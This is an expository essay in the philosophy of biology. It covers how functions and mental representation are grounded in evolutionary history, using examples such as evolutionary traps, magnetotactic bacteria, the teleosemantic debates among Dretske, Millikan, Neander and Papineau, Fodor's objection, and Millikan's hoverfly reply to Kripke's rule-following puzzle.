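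The same failure in the same surroundings can be a malfunction in one person and not in another. Mammals normally stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, when they are weaned, because making it any longer would waste resources. In some human populations, milk became an important food for adults, and selection favoured people who kept making the enzyme. By Griffiths and Matthewson's reasoning, an adult of northern European descent who can't digest lactose has a dysfunction, but an adult of East Asian descent who reacts the same way to the same glass of milk does not. They think there may be no sharp answer for people of mixed ancestry. On this view, the standard comes from history, so examining the two people's guts alone would not settle whether either has a dysfunction.

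### When a reliable cue misleads

Animals can rarely observe directly what matters to their reproduction. A migratory bird has little time to choose a breeding site, and much of what makes a site good, such as food for the chicks, can't be observed yet. According to *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*, such birds rely on cues such as vegetation structure, shelter from predators and the presence of other birds. A cue has to be available when the bird chooses and indicate what the site will be like later.

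Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, describe what happens when people suddenly alter an environment and break the link between a cue and its usual outcome. They call the result an evolutionary trap if the animal's response to the cue now reduces its survival or reproduction. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap in which the response is a choice of habitat. The cue is still present and the animal still responds to it. In Millikan's terms, the missing Normal condition is that the cue goes with the thing that made the response worthwhile.

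A trap therefore differs from the water flea's failure. The presence of predators is still a fairly good sign that more will come, so the flea's rule works on average even though it sometimes fails. For an insect among shiny roads, polarized light may no longer be a good sign of water, and following it can fail repeatedly.

Robertson and Blumstein (2019) explain that in the worst traps, animals can prefer the behaviour that leads to the lowest fitness. This is strong evidence that their behaviour is orderly. An animal choosing at random between a good site and a bad one would choose the good one half the time, so an animal that reliably chooses the bad one must still be able to tell them apart. The insects lay their eggs on roads and buildings because these surfaces have more of a particular property that water also has. Seabirds also show a preference when they choose floating plastic over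 fish, another trap mentioned in *The evolution of personality disorders*.

The same facts are evidence against a malfunction, because the insects that most reliably mistake a road for a stream are those whose detection of polarized light works properly. An insect whose damaged eyes could not detect polarized light would presumably be less likely to lay its eggs on a road. It would also be less likely to find a stream, but where there are enough roads, the defect might do it no harm.

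Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, selected for different choices of host plant in a laboratory population of two-spotted spider mites, using three treatments over ten generations. They also measured how much the mites benefited from their choice of plant before and after selection. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato at the start and still did at the end, although Mortier and Bonte had expected the preference to evolve. By then it had become maladaptive. They describe this as a trap that emerged from adaptation, so a cue can lose its value because the animals have changed, not only because their environment has. The experiment used one population in artificial conditions, so it doesn't show how often this happens in the wild.

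Some animals can learn to escape a trap. A bird that loses a brood may settle somewhere else the next year. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps give an animal only one chance in its life to respond, so it can't learn. An insect that lays all its eggs at once on a road, for example, has none left to lay elsewhere. The paper adds that natural selection is often too slow to keep up with the changes people make.

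Not every failure in a new environment is a misdirected preference. Street lighting makes a female glow-worm's light harder for a male to see, and it may also stun him so that he stops moving, according to The Conversation's *Light pollution is taking the sparkle out of glow worm mating*. A stunned male stops searching rather than heading to the wrong place. This effect is still regular, and researchers can study its cause. It is harmful because adult females do not feed and have the energy to glow for only a limited number of nights.

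Other animals respond well to sudden change. *Rapid environmental change in games* presents the hypothesis that both good and bad responses depend on which cues animals evolved to use in their ancestral settings and how they evolved to respond to them. If so, predicting what an insect will do near a road requires knowing that its ancestors found water by its polarized light, as well as that they laid their eggs in it.

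## When several functions fit the same history

An insect's egg-laying might be for putting eggs in water or for putting them where polarized light is strongest. These were the same places while the strongest polarized light came from water. When it comes from a road instead, the two functions would require laying eggs in different places, and the insect's history seems to fit both equally well. Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1980s, often using an even simpler organism as their example.

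### Dretske's magnetic bacteria

Some bacteria that live in underwater mud contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals. The crystals align the cell with the Earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. Kirschvink, in *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria*, explains that the cells normally live in the oxygen-poor zone where mud meets water. If something stirs up the mud and leaves them in oxygen-rich water, northern species swim rapidly towards magnetic north. In the Northern Hemisphere the field points down as well as north, so a cell that follows it ends up back in the mud.

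In the Southern Hemisphere the field slopes the other way. A northern cell moved there would still swim towards magnetic north, but this would take it up into water with more oxygen, where it could die.

The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed these bacteria in 1986 while trying to explain how a physical state can be about something, and so can be mistaken, without assuming a mind that interprets it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake". He suggested that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Since things can fail to perform their functions, a state could then represent something that isn't there. The alignment of the cell's magnet looked like a simple example. In the encyclopedia's version, a bar magnet draws the cell upwards to its death.

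Whether Dretske had found a case of error depends on what the alignment was supposed to indicate. If it was the direction of oxygen-free water, the lured cell's state is wrong. But past cells reached that water by following the field, so the alignment could equally have been supposed to indicate magnetic north. Then the state is correct, and the cell is just unlucky to be somewhere that north isn't safe. Dretske concluded that he couldn't count this as a clear case of error.

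There are at least three candidate functions, because "north" could mean the direction of the Earth's field or of whatever field surrounds the cell. The bar magnet and the change of hemisphere divide these candidates in different ways.

| **New situation** | **Follow the surrounding field** | **Follow the Earth's field** | **Reach water with little oxygen** |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar magnet lures the cell upwards in its home pond | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
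| Someone moves the cell to a pond in the Southern Hemisphere | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Someone who tried only the bar magnet couldn't tell the second function from the third, and someone who tried only the other hemisphere couldn't tell the first from the second. One new situation may therefore leave several candidates standing. (Researchers face the same difficulty with agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level.)

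Dretske's own solution was to require learning. Suppose the cell could also find oxygen-free water by sensing dim light. Its state would then correlate with "magnetic north or dim light" rather than with magnetic north alone, and any fixed list of cues produces a similar rival for what the state represents. A creature that could keep learning new ways to detect oxygen-free water would have no fixed list. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature's list is eventually complete. The requirement would also mean that inborn perceptual systems could never be mistaken, which is hard to believe. By 1988, Dretske no longer treated learning as necessary for a state to have content (what it represents).

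### Judging the state by what made the behaviour succeed

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by appeal to functions. Millikan's version focuses on how other parts of the organism, which she calls the state's consumers, use the state. For the bacterium, the consumer is whatever makes the cell swim in the direction that the magnet has turned it.

Millikan replied to Dretske in 1991 that it makes no difference to these mechanisms whether the magnet points to magnetic north, geomagnetic north or the North Star. Their success depends on it pointing towards less oxygen. This is a Normal condition, since past cells that swam into oxygen-rich water gained nothing from it. On this view, the state of the cell in the southern pond is an error and not just bad luck.

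Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general rule for identifying what a state represents. If a state R leads a consumer to produce behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve E, then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E. In the bacterium, R is the magnet's alignment, B is swimming forwards and E is reaching low-oxygen water, so C is that such water lies ahead.

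The recipe works well for alarm calls. Vervet monkeys in Kenya look up when they hear one of their calls, which is sensible if an eagle is coming. Papineau imagines that they also give this call for fast-moving clouds and aeroplanes, so often that most of the calls are false alarms. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up at a cloud has never helped a monkey survive. A theory that based the call's meaning on its causes would have to explain why it doesn't mean "eagle or cloud or aeroplane", a meaning that would make all the false alarms true.

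It is harder to say where E stops. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and in the usual simplified example these are mostly flies. A frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt, which suggests that its brain state represents a fly. But it also gains nothing from a fly it can't swallow or digest. If we keep reasoning this way, the state represents something like "thing that will help me reproduce", and so does every other state in every other animal.

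Papineau stops the slide with an idea from Karen Neander. Each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we treat it as a single component. The heart's specific function is to pump. Pumping helps to circulate oxygen, but if oxygen doesn't circulate, the lungs may be what failed. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has performed its specific function once it has caught a fly, even if the stomach then fails. Papineau had argued in 2003 that there was no definite answer about the frog, but Neander's idea changed his mind.

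The idea helps less clearly with the bacterium, where the rivals come before the benefit in the causal chain. The magnet's most immediate effect is to line the cell up with the field, which is the description that Millikan and Papineau want to avoid. They can answer that the relevant component is the whole steering system, including the parts that swim. But that system's job could be described as moving the cell along the field or as getting it to safe water. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes much the same complaint about frogs. The mechanism that turns a frog towards its prey can be described as turning it towards food or towards small, dark, moving things, so pointing to the consumer raises the same question about the consumer's own function.

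The encyclopedia suggests that, in Millikan's theory, Normal conditions do more than consumers to determine what a state represents. Normal conditions help, but the Normal explanation of how past cells survived has to include both that the magnet lined up with the field and that the field led to water with less oxygen. Millikan needs a reason for counting the second as what the state represents and the first as merely how the cell reached that water.

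A human example shows how the choice of consumer affects what a desire is for. Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* considers the desire to eat something sweet. When our mental capacities evolved, sweet things contained sugar, which gave our ancestors energy. Kingsbury argues that Millikan's theory still doesn't make this a desire for sugar, because the digestive system, which needs the sugar, doesn't use the desire as a representation. The mechanisms that reason and cause behaviour do use it. They combine it with beliefs about where the sweet things are, and send someone to the desk drawer for chocolate. Sugarless candy therefore satisfies the desire, even though the environment has changed and sweet things no longer always contain sugar.

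This is a plausible description of the desire, but the bacterium example would lead us to expect the opposite, since there the useful thing was chosen over the cue. Jerry Fodor suspected that Millikan had looked at what people want before deciding what their desires are for. Kingsbury answers that the function of a desire is just to bring about some state of affairs, and that we look at what people want only to find out which one. This answers the charge of circularity, but it gives us no way to identify that state of affairs for a creature whose wants we can't already recognise.

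### Judging the state by what the mechanism responds to

Neander starts instead with the mechanism that produces the state. Selection can favour a mechanism for the way it responds to something. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of producing melatonin in response to dimming light. But selection can't have favoured a mechanism for responding to something if the mechanism never responded to it. A frog's visual system responds to how a thing looks and moves, but it can't respond to nutritional value. So on Neander's view, the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. The system spread because such things were usually food, but the state doesn't represent them as food.

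The same reasoning applies to the magnet, which responds to a magnetic field and not to oxygen. The cell in the southern pond then detects the field correctly and ends up in the wrong water through bad luck.

Mistakes are still possible on Neander's view. A frog with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even its own limbs, and its state then misrepresents what is in front of it. Similarly, a strong enough magnetic field can reverse the bacterium's own magnet, after which it swims south in its home pond. It no longer responds to the field in the way that selection favoured, so it is in error on both Neander's view and Millikan's.

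Her theory also has to explain why seeing a chair doesn't merely represent the light that comes from the chair, since the visual system responds to both. Neander's test has two parts. A system's state R represents C, and not some nearer cause of R, if:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer cause, this was because responding to the nearer cause was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

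We respond to the light as a means of responding to the chair. Oxygen-free water fails the first part of the test, because it doesn't cause the magnet to turn. But the test might well favor the Earth's field over whatever field surrounds the cell, since past cells responded to the field around them as a means of responding to the Earth's. In that case the bar magnet would cause a genuine mistake, but the change of hemisphere would not.

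Garson and Papineau compare the two approaches using the rat whose brain kept the connection from its "red" neuron to feeding because red things in its surroundings were edible. Suppose the rat now finds a red plastic bead. On the usual consumer-based view, activity in that connection represents something edible, so the rat is mistaken about the bead. On Neander's view, it represents something red, so the rat is right. Garson and Papineau don't choose between these views because their argument that learning can create new representations works with either.

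Neander and her opponents disagree only about whether the rat's perception of the bead is false. They agree that the connection survived because it responded to red things, which got the rat fed. A complete record of the rat's history would not settle the disagreement, because nobody disputes what is in the record. Both sides can also accept that biting the bead does the rat no good and that nothing in its brain is broken.

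Papineau thinks Neander went wrong with the frog by assuming that a trait in a healthy animal can't fail just because its environment is unhelpful. If Papineau is right, the distinction between failing and malfunctioning removes one reason for Neander's view. A frog could be in a false state even when every part of it is healthy, just as a diver's healthy lungs fail underwater. But Neander has another reason, which is that scientists who study vision normally assume the brain represents a thing's visible features before anything invisible about it, such as whether it is nutritious. She thinks descriptions in terms of visible features are more useful to these scientists.

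The philosopher Paul Pietroski uses imaginary creatures called kimu to argue against consumer-based theories. The kimu are colour-blind, and predators called snorf hunt them in the valley at dawn. A mutation then gives some kimu a brain state that red things trigger, and they like being in it. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, so they survive and the mutation spreads. Intuitively, their brain state represents red. But going towards red things helped only when it took them away from the snorf, so on Millikan's theory the state represents a place with fewer snorf. Pietroski points out that the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf, and that they might not even recognise a snorf if they saw one.

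Millikan accepts the odd-sounding result. She thinks a state can represent something other than what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise, which can't see that something is nutritious, could never represent anything as food. Papineau suspects that people who find her answer absurd are assuming the kimu have more of a mind than the story gives them. If the kimu had a general-purpose visual system that they also used to find apples or avoid blood, red would be what all these uses had in common, and on his theory they would represent red. If the state only gets them away from snorf, he sees nothing very wrong with saying that it represents the absence of snorf.

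The flag does show which cue controls the kimu's behaviour. Neander's description is therefore the one to use for predicting where they will go, or which way a transported bacterium will swim. Millikan could accept the prediction and still say that the kimu are making a mistake, because knowing what a state causes an animal to do in a new place doesn't settle what would have to be true for this to help it. That leaves open which description gives *the* function, and Fodor thought that selection could never determine this.

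### Fodor's objection

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor considers a pond where all the flies are small black dots and all the small black dots are flies. A frog that snaps at dots there catches as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies, so selection affects both frogs in the same way. We can describe the frog's ability as snapping at flies or as snapping at dots, but the choice is ours and doesn't come from nature.

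He then extends this from mental states to traits of every kind. Selecting something is different from selecting *for* it. If you choose a group of elephants, and elephants live in Africa, you have chosen things that live in Africa, but you may have chosen them for their big ears. Claims about what something was selected for therefore depend on what would have happened if the two properties had come apart. Fodor could think of two things that might settle this:

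- The first is an intention. A grandmother who breeds zinnias for market selects for a high price, even if the flowers with the best price always have the most elaborate roots, because price is what she has in mind. But natural selection has no mind.
- The second is a law, such as a law that large animals outcompete small ones. But size helps in some circumstances and harms in others, and the world is full of both large and small animals. Fodor doubts that there are any such laws.

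Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection can't explain how traits are distributed in populations, and he and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini defended a version of this argument in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). The philosopher Elliott Sober was unpersuaded by Fodor's argument. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), he remarks that the conclusion is immodest for an argument that Fodor calls merely "putative".

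If Fodor were right, historical theories of function would be in trouble even under normal conditions, before anyone moved a bacterium to a new environment. Hearts always thump when they pump, so on his view selection couldn't have favoured them for one effect and not the other.

The usual reply is that selection *for* a property depends on which property caused the selection. Sober illustrated this in 1984 with a child's toy, which Artiga (2011) describes in detail in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. The toy has three levels, with holes between them that get smaller towards the bottom. Someone puts in small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones, and shakes it. Only the red balls, which are also the only small ones, reach the bottom. They get there because they are small, and the toy doesn't need a mind for this to be true. A small green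 ball would have fallen through too, and a large red one would have stayed at the top.

Fodor discusses a similar machine that sorts pebbles by shape, and agrees that it sorts for shape and not colour. He says this follows from how the machine works, not from laws of selection. He adds that the machine would do the same with only one pebble in it, whereas Darwinian selection needs competitors.

This concession seems to provide most of what a historical theory needs. If the structure of a machine can determine what would have happened to a green pebble, then the way flies nourish frogs can determine what would have happened to frogs that ate specks of dirt. Frogs, unlike pebbles, compete with one another, but that only affects how much difference a good meal makes to a frog's descendants. It doesn't affect whether the food or the blackness fed the frog, since two properties can have different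 effects even if they occur together in every actual case.

Fodor also raised harder pairs, such as having three sides and having three angles, where no possible figure could have one property without the other. One reply is that two properties with all the same effects may be one property under two names. Even if they are distinct, no new environment could separate them, so these pairs don't affect the bacterium example.

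### What causal explanation leaves open

Every time a northern bacterium swam back to the mud, it also moved slightly closer to the Arctic. No cell lived longer because of this, so moving closer to the Arctic is not the magnet's function. The causal reply can rule out rival functions of this kind.

Sober's method separates properties that had some causal role from properties that had none, but the properties that philosophers argue over all had one. The method therefore can't be used to choose between following the field and reaching safe water, because both were causes of the cells' survival. Artiga makes this point about the frog. Frogs wouldn't have caught flies if flies had not been black moving dots, and catching them would have been useless if they had not been food.

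Some philosophers try to go further by asking what would have evolved if the properties had not occurred together. They argue that the frog's state represents flies, because frogs would not have evolved to catch black dots that were not flies, and would have evolved to catch red triangles if flies had looked like that. The magnetic bacteria come close to a real test of this reasoning. Those native to the Southern Hemisphere, where swimming south takes a cell down, mostly swim south. The cue is reversed but the destination is the same, which suggests that the destination is what matters.

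But Artiga denies that this kind of reasoning applies Sober's method. With the toy, one changes the ball and asks whether it still gets to the bottom, whereas here one changes the flies and then lets the frog evolve a different visual system. What would have evolved can also depend on irrelevant facts. If flies had lacked some nourishing protein, frogs might have evolved to hunt other animals that contained it. But if those animals had been too fast or too poisonous, frogs might have kept to flies and adapted to whatever flies did contain. It would be strange if what a frog's state represents today depended on how fast some other animal can run. So the southern bacteria are good evidence about why magnetic steering is useful, but they don't show what the alignment represents in a northern cell.

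The argument also leads to the kind of conclusion that Papineau was trying to avoid. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths pointed out in 1995 that frogs would equally have stopped evolving to catch flies if flies had not increased their fitness. By the same reasoning, every frog would be representing "a fitness-enhancing thing".

Goode and Griffiths think the indeterminacy is real but harmless, and that we don't have to choose one description. A neuroanatomist can say that the frog detects moving black dots, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a population geneticist that it detects whatever raises its fitness. Artiga objects that what a frog represents would then depend on the interests of the person describing it, which is unacceptable in a theory meant to explain representation as part of nature.

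His objection has force against a theory of representation, where we want to know whether a state is true or false, but much less against a theory of function. Neander gives the example of an antelope whose altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope move to higher ground, where the summer grazing is better. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects. If a fence now keeps the antelope off the high ground, its haemoglobin still takes up oxygen but no longer gets it better grazing. We can describe what has gone wrong without deciding which effect was the real function.

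The same description fits the bacterium in the southern pond. Its magnet still steers it along the field, as its ancestors' magnets did, but this no longer takes it to water with little oxygen. We can therefore say where the process failed and that the cell is worse off, without deciding whether the magnet's alignment is also *false*. For something as simple as a bacterium, there may be no fact that settles that question.

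Past cells steered along the field, and by doing so they reached safe water. The rule "go north in the Northern Hemisphere and south everywhere else" also fits every past case, but no cell ever had a mechanism that worked that way. Millikan has a separate argument against counting rules like this as rivals.

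## Millikan's argument that history covers cases never met

### Kripke's problem about addition

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who says that the answer should have been 5. The sceptic's suggestion is that you have always used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

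x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic grants that your memory is sound and that 68 plus 57 really is 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains, the question is what makes it true that you meant addition by "plus", not how you know what you meant. The problem arises however good you are at arithmetic, because everyone has some number that they have never reached, and the sceptic can make quus differ from addition there.

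The sceptic can also reinterpret any method you say you had in mind. Suppose that to add two numbers, you count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic can say that by "count" you meant "quount", which is the same as counting for small heaps but different for large ones. If you add instructions about how to count, the sceptic can reinterpret those in the same way.

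A more promising reply is that you meant addition because you were disposed to answer 125, whether or not anyone asked. Kripke has three objections to this:

- People are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, this reply implies that she is correctly working out some other function.
- Some numbers are too large for any human brain to add, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum.
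- A disposition determines what you *will* answer, but what you mean is supposed to determine what you *should* answer.

Kripke concluded, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about a speaker makes it true that she means one function rather than the other. He then tried to save ordinary talk about meaning by appealing to agreement among speakers. Millikan thinks there is such a fact, and that we can find it by looking at evolutionary history.

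Millikan first treats meaning to follow a rule as a way of having a purpose, so that a wrong answer is a failure to do what one was trying to do. We represent some of our purposes in words or images. But a representation has to guide us in one way rather than another, and if that took a further represented purpose, we would need an endless series of them. So there must be some purposes that nobody represents. Millikan identifies these with proper functions, and she starts with an animal that almost certainly has no rules in its head.

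### How a male hoverfly intercepts a female

Males of many hoverfly species spend much of the day hovering in one spot and dart after any female that passes. Millikan takes the details from the biologists Collett and Land. A female cruises at about 8 metres per second. Females are all about the same size, so a male first detects one at a fairly constant distance of about 0.7 metres. He then turns to fly roughly the way she is going and accelerates, at a constant 30 to 35 metres per second squared, until their paths meet. If he turned to face her instead, he would end up pointing at the place she had just left, because she covers 0.7 metres in less than a tenth of a second.

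The size of his turn follows a simple rule:

turn = image angle − (1/10 × angular velocity of the image) ± 180°

The image angle is how far the female's image is from the centre of the male's view, and the angular velocity is how fast the image is moving, in degrees per second. Both are positive to the right and negative to the left.

Suppose that the image is 60 degrees to the right and moving further right at 100 degrees per second. A tenth of 100 is 10, and 60 − 10 = 50. Subtracting 180 gives −130, so he turns 130 degrees to the left. (Adding 180 gives a turn of 230 degrees to the right, which leaves him facing the same way.)

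If the female is flying straight at the male, her image stays still and the rule turns him directly away from her, which is the direction she is flying. If she is going to pass to one side, her image moves, and the middle term corrects for that by an amount that depends on her distance and speed. Dividing a distance of 0.7 metres by a speed of 8 metres per second gives about 0.09 seconds, close to the tenth in the rule. The rule therefore reflects the usual distance and speed of females, although the male measures neither.

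In Millikan's terms, a male with this image on his retina has the biological purpose of turning 130 degrees, even if no hoverfly before him ever had an image at exactly 60 degrees moving at exactly 100 degrees per second. Kripke's sceptic would object that the male's history leaves open what he should do, because the numbers are new. Few people would agree, since the objection seems odd, but the reason for dismissing it is less obvious.

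### A rule with a gap in it

Suppose that, by chance, no female in history ever approached a male so that her image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The range is not special. A female crossing directly in front of him at the usual distance and speed would produce an image moving at about 650. Millikan describes what she calls the quoverfly rule, after Kripke's quus. It requires the male to do nothing between 500 and 510 and to make the ordinary turn at every other angular velocity.

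Now a female appears, with her image 60 degrees to the right and moving right at 505 degrees per second. The ordinary rule requires the male to turn 170.5 degrees to the left, while the quoverfly rule requires him to stay where he is. Every male that ever caught a female conformed to both rules, so we can't determine from past cases alone which one the turning mechanism is for.

Millikan's argument that it is for the ordinary rule can be set out in steps:

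1. The mechanism has the function of producing conformity to a rule only if past conformity to that rule helps explain why the mechanism exists.
2. The past successes conformed both to the ordinary rule and to the quoverfly rule.
3. If we can drop a qualification from an explanation and the explanation is just as closely connected to what it explains, the qualification was never part of it.
4. We can drop the exemption for 500 to 510 in this way, because no male ever caught a female thanks to the exemption.
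5. So conformity to the ordinary rule explains the successes, and producing it is the mechanism's function.
6. The ordinary rule applies at 505 degrees per second, so a male that does nothing there fails to do what the mechanism is for.

The third step is the same test we used to show that a red, fur-lined coat's colour doesn't help explain why it is warm. Most of the argument's force comes from the contrast between the first two steps. Kripke's sceptic looks for a rule that fits the past, and infinitely many do. Millikan looks for the rule that explains why the mechanism still exists, which gives her a reason to exclude nearly all the others.

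Functions can still have exceptions. Imagine that small objects moving at 500 to 510 degrees per second had usually been wasps, which ate the males that chased them. Males that stayed put at those speeds would have left more descendants, and the exemption would then explain part of the mechanism's success. The gut slows down during a sprint, which is a real exception of this kind. An exception must have helped the ancestors, so a function can't have one for a situation that none of them met.

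### When every fly has the same blind spot

Millikan then considers a harder version of the example. Suppose the only way to build this kind of mechanism leaves it with a blind spot, so that an image moving at 500 to 510 degrees per second produces no reaction. Every normal male has the blind spot, including every male that has ever mated. The quoverfly rule now fits all the past successes and also describes exactly what any healthy male would do.

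Millikan argues that normal hoverflies conform to the ordinary rule, but not very accurately. Staying still at those speeds never helped any male to reproduce, so the mechanism isn't for that. Someone who based the rule on dispositions would have to say instead that the flies are following the quoverfly rule perfectly.

Dispositions and functions also differ in more familiar cases. A blind male hoverfly has the purpose of turning but lacks the disposition to do it, and a healthy one is disposed to squash when someone steps on him, though squashing is not one of his purposes.

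The blind spot also removes an easier defence of the ordinary rule, which appeals to how the mechanism works. In the original example, a fly's nerves presumably respond to 505 degrees per second much as they do to 499, and a fly that really followed the quoverfly rule would need an extra part to switch the response off. With the blind spot, the mechanism itself has the gap, so only the explanation of past successes still favours the ordinary rule.

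An opponent could therefore say that the mechanism that spread had a gap, that it helped the ancestors only at speeds outside the gap, and that there is no reason for its function to extend to speeds at which it has never worked. Millikan has to answer that we explain a successful catch at 300 degrees per second by how the turn depends on the image, and that what the eye would have done at 505 is irrelevant. That seems right, but it relies on stating the dependence as one general formula. Someone could instead list the angular velocities that past males actually responded to, with the correct turn for each, and the list would include nothing in the gap. This explanation would be far clumsier, but it would still cover every past success.

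The blind-spot fly's failure is also hard to classify as either a malfunction or the result of an unsuitable environment. When a female passes at 505 degrees per second, the fly fails to do something his turning mechanism is for. The cause is inside him, unlike the water in a diver's lungs, but nothing in him is broken, because he is built just as his successful ancestors were. His failure seems best described as a limit of a healthy mechanism. Evidently, a trait can have a function that no member of the species has ever been able to perform in full.

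### Catching females and chasing everything

Male hoverflies are not fussy. According to the description that Millikan quotes, they go after pebbles, distant birds and midges so small that a person can hardly see them. A male's behaviour therefore fits at least three rules:

- **The proximal rule** is the turning rule. It concerns only how he responds to a moving spot on his retina.
- **The distal rule** is "If you see a female, catch it." It concerns what happens in the world outside him.
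- **The overkill rule** is to dart off after anything that takes up about half a degree of his view, whatever it is.

Whether the male hoverfly conforms to the proximal rule depends mostly on whether his body is working properly. Conforming to the distal rule also depends on the wind, the female's size and speed, and perhaps her willingness. He is therefore much worse at catching females than at turning correctly, though he conforms to the overkill rule very reliably.

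Reliability doesn't decide which of these is a function, just as it doesn't for sperm. Only catching females led to descendants, so the distal rule is one of the fly's biological purposes and the overkill rule is not. The proximal rule is also a purpose, because the Normal explanation of how his ancestors caught females begins with the turn. When he chases a distant bird, he is turning as he is supposed to, but everything else he does is, in Millikan's terms, by accident. Performing a function need not be good for the animal, since he may attract a bird that would not otherwise have noticed him, and be eaten.

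The same distal rule can go with a different proximal rule. A male housefly also has the biological purpose of catching females, but he follows the female by continually turning towards her instead of setting an interception course.

The proximal and overkill rules are harder to separate than Millikan suggests. A bird at the right distance makes the right sort of image, so in a place with birds, following the proximal rule is the same thing as chasing birds. Millikan accepts that following the rule leads to chasing birds, but counts only the proximal rule as a purpose because it appears in the explanation of past matings. But the turn helped only when the image came from a female. By that standard, the function might be to make the turn when the image comes from a female, and this qualification helps explain the past successes, which the exemption for 500 to 510 did not. Millikan could correctly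 answer that the mechanism can respond only to the image, but that describes how the mechanism operates, and she wanted the explanation of past successes to determine its purpose.

This problem doesn't affect her conclusion about the gap. A female whose image moves at 505 degrees per second is still a female, so the distal rule requires the male to go after her whatever we decide about the turn.

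More recent experiments suggest that at least one species starts its chases less rigidly than the overkill rule implies. Thyselius, Ogawa and colleagues (2023), in *Hoverfly (Eristalis tenax) pursuit of artificial targets*, kept hoverflies in a clear box one metre across and pulled black beads through it on a fishing line at up to 2 metres per second. The males began pursuits when the bead spanned anywhere from half a degree to 22 degrees of their view, at distances of 6 to 91 centimetres. The researchers think it unlikely that the males used a strict rule about apparent size or speed to decide when to start, at least indoors. This doesn't refute the turning rule, because it concerns what triggers a chase rather than how far the male turns, and the males gave only a few clear pursuits an hour. Millikan's argument needs only that some rule of this kind exists, but anyone applying the argument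 to a real animal has to find out what the rule is, and a formula that worked in one set of experiments may be incomplete.

### Whether the exemption is really an addition

The philosopher Stephen Yablo raised the most direct challenge to the argument in *Naturalistic Reduction* (2011), an MIT class handout. He imagines a "bent" rule under which the hoverfly is supposed to destroy itself if it meets an angular velocity in a small range that never occurred. He observes that Millikan's case depends on strong claims about what really explains reproductive success, and asks why exactly the quoverfly rule isn't explanatory.

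Millikan would reply that the exemption in the quoverfly rule is surplus. But suppose "quurn" means to make the ordinary turn if the image is moving at any speed outside 500 to 510 degrees per second, and to stay still if it is inside that range. The quoverfly rule is then simply to quurn. The ordinary rule now needs a qualification, because it requires the male to quurn except between 500 and 510, where he must turn. In this vocabulary, the surplus test wrongly removes that qualification and leaves the quoverfly rule.

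Nelson Goodman had raised the same kind of problem about colours with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Everything green that anyone has examined before that date is also grue. Millikan relies on her assumption that some descriptions really are simpler than others to exclude such words. She says this assumption rests on an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, or between a law of nature and a regularity that merely happens to hold. She wanted to answer Kripke, and she doesn't think she also has to defend common-sense ideas about what the world contains.

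This division is fair. Kripke's sceptic lets us appeal to any fact, and we would ordinarily appeal to facts about which things are really alike. Inventing a word also changes nothing in the fly. Turning at 505 degrees per second is like turning at 499, and staying still isn't like either, whatever we call it. But for a reader who thinks that similarity depends on our language or interests, the fly's history leaves the gap open.

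Accepting natural kinds may not be enough, either. In *Realism, Reference and Grue (Why Metaphysical Realism Cannot Solve the Grue Paradox)*, McGowan argues that someone who believes in objective kinds still needs an objective distinction between the properties we can properly use in inductive reasoning and the rest. McGowan is writing about Goodman's puzzle, but Millikan needs a similar distinction in the hoverfly case. It must be an objective fact that turning, rather than quurning, belongs in the explanation, even if both describe something real.

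The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a related answer to Kripke in 1983. In his view, adding is a more natural thing to do than "quadding", which is worse "by a disjunction", since it means doing one thing with small numbers or another with large ones. That makes addition the more eligible thing to mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) collects several objections to this, and they don't all affect Millikan equally:

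- Paul Boghossian (2015) sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. This is a problem for any use of Millikan's argument to settle what "plus" means, but less of one for a fly, whose rule concerns moving images and turns.
- Merino-Rajme (2015) argues that naturalness can't explain why anyone *ought* to answer 125. Millikan has a separate explanation of the "ought", since she gets it from the purpose. She needs naturalness only to say which purpose it is.
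- We seem to know what we mean without working out which function is most natural. A hoverfly doesn't have to know anything about its rule, and Millikan says she isn't trying to show that what we mean is open to introspection.

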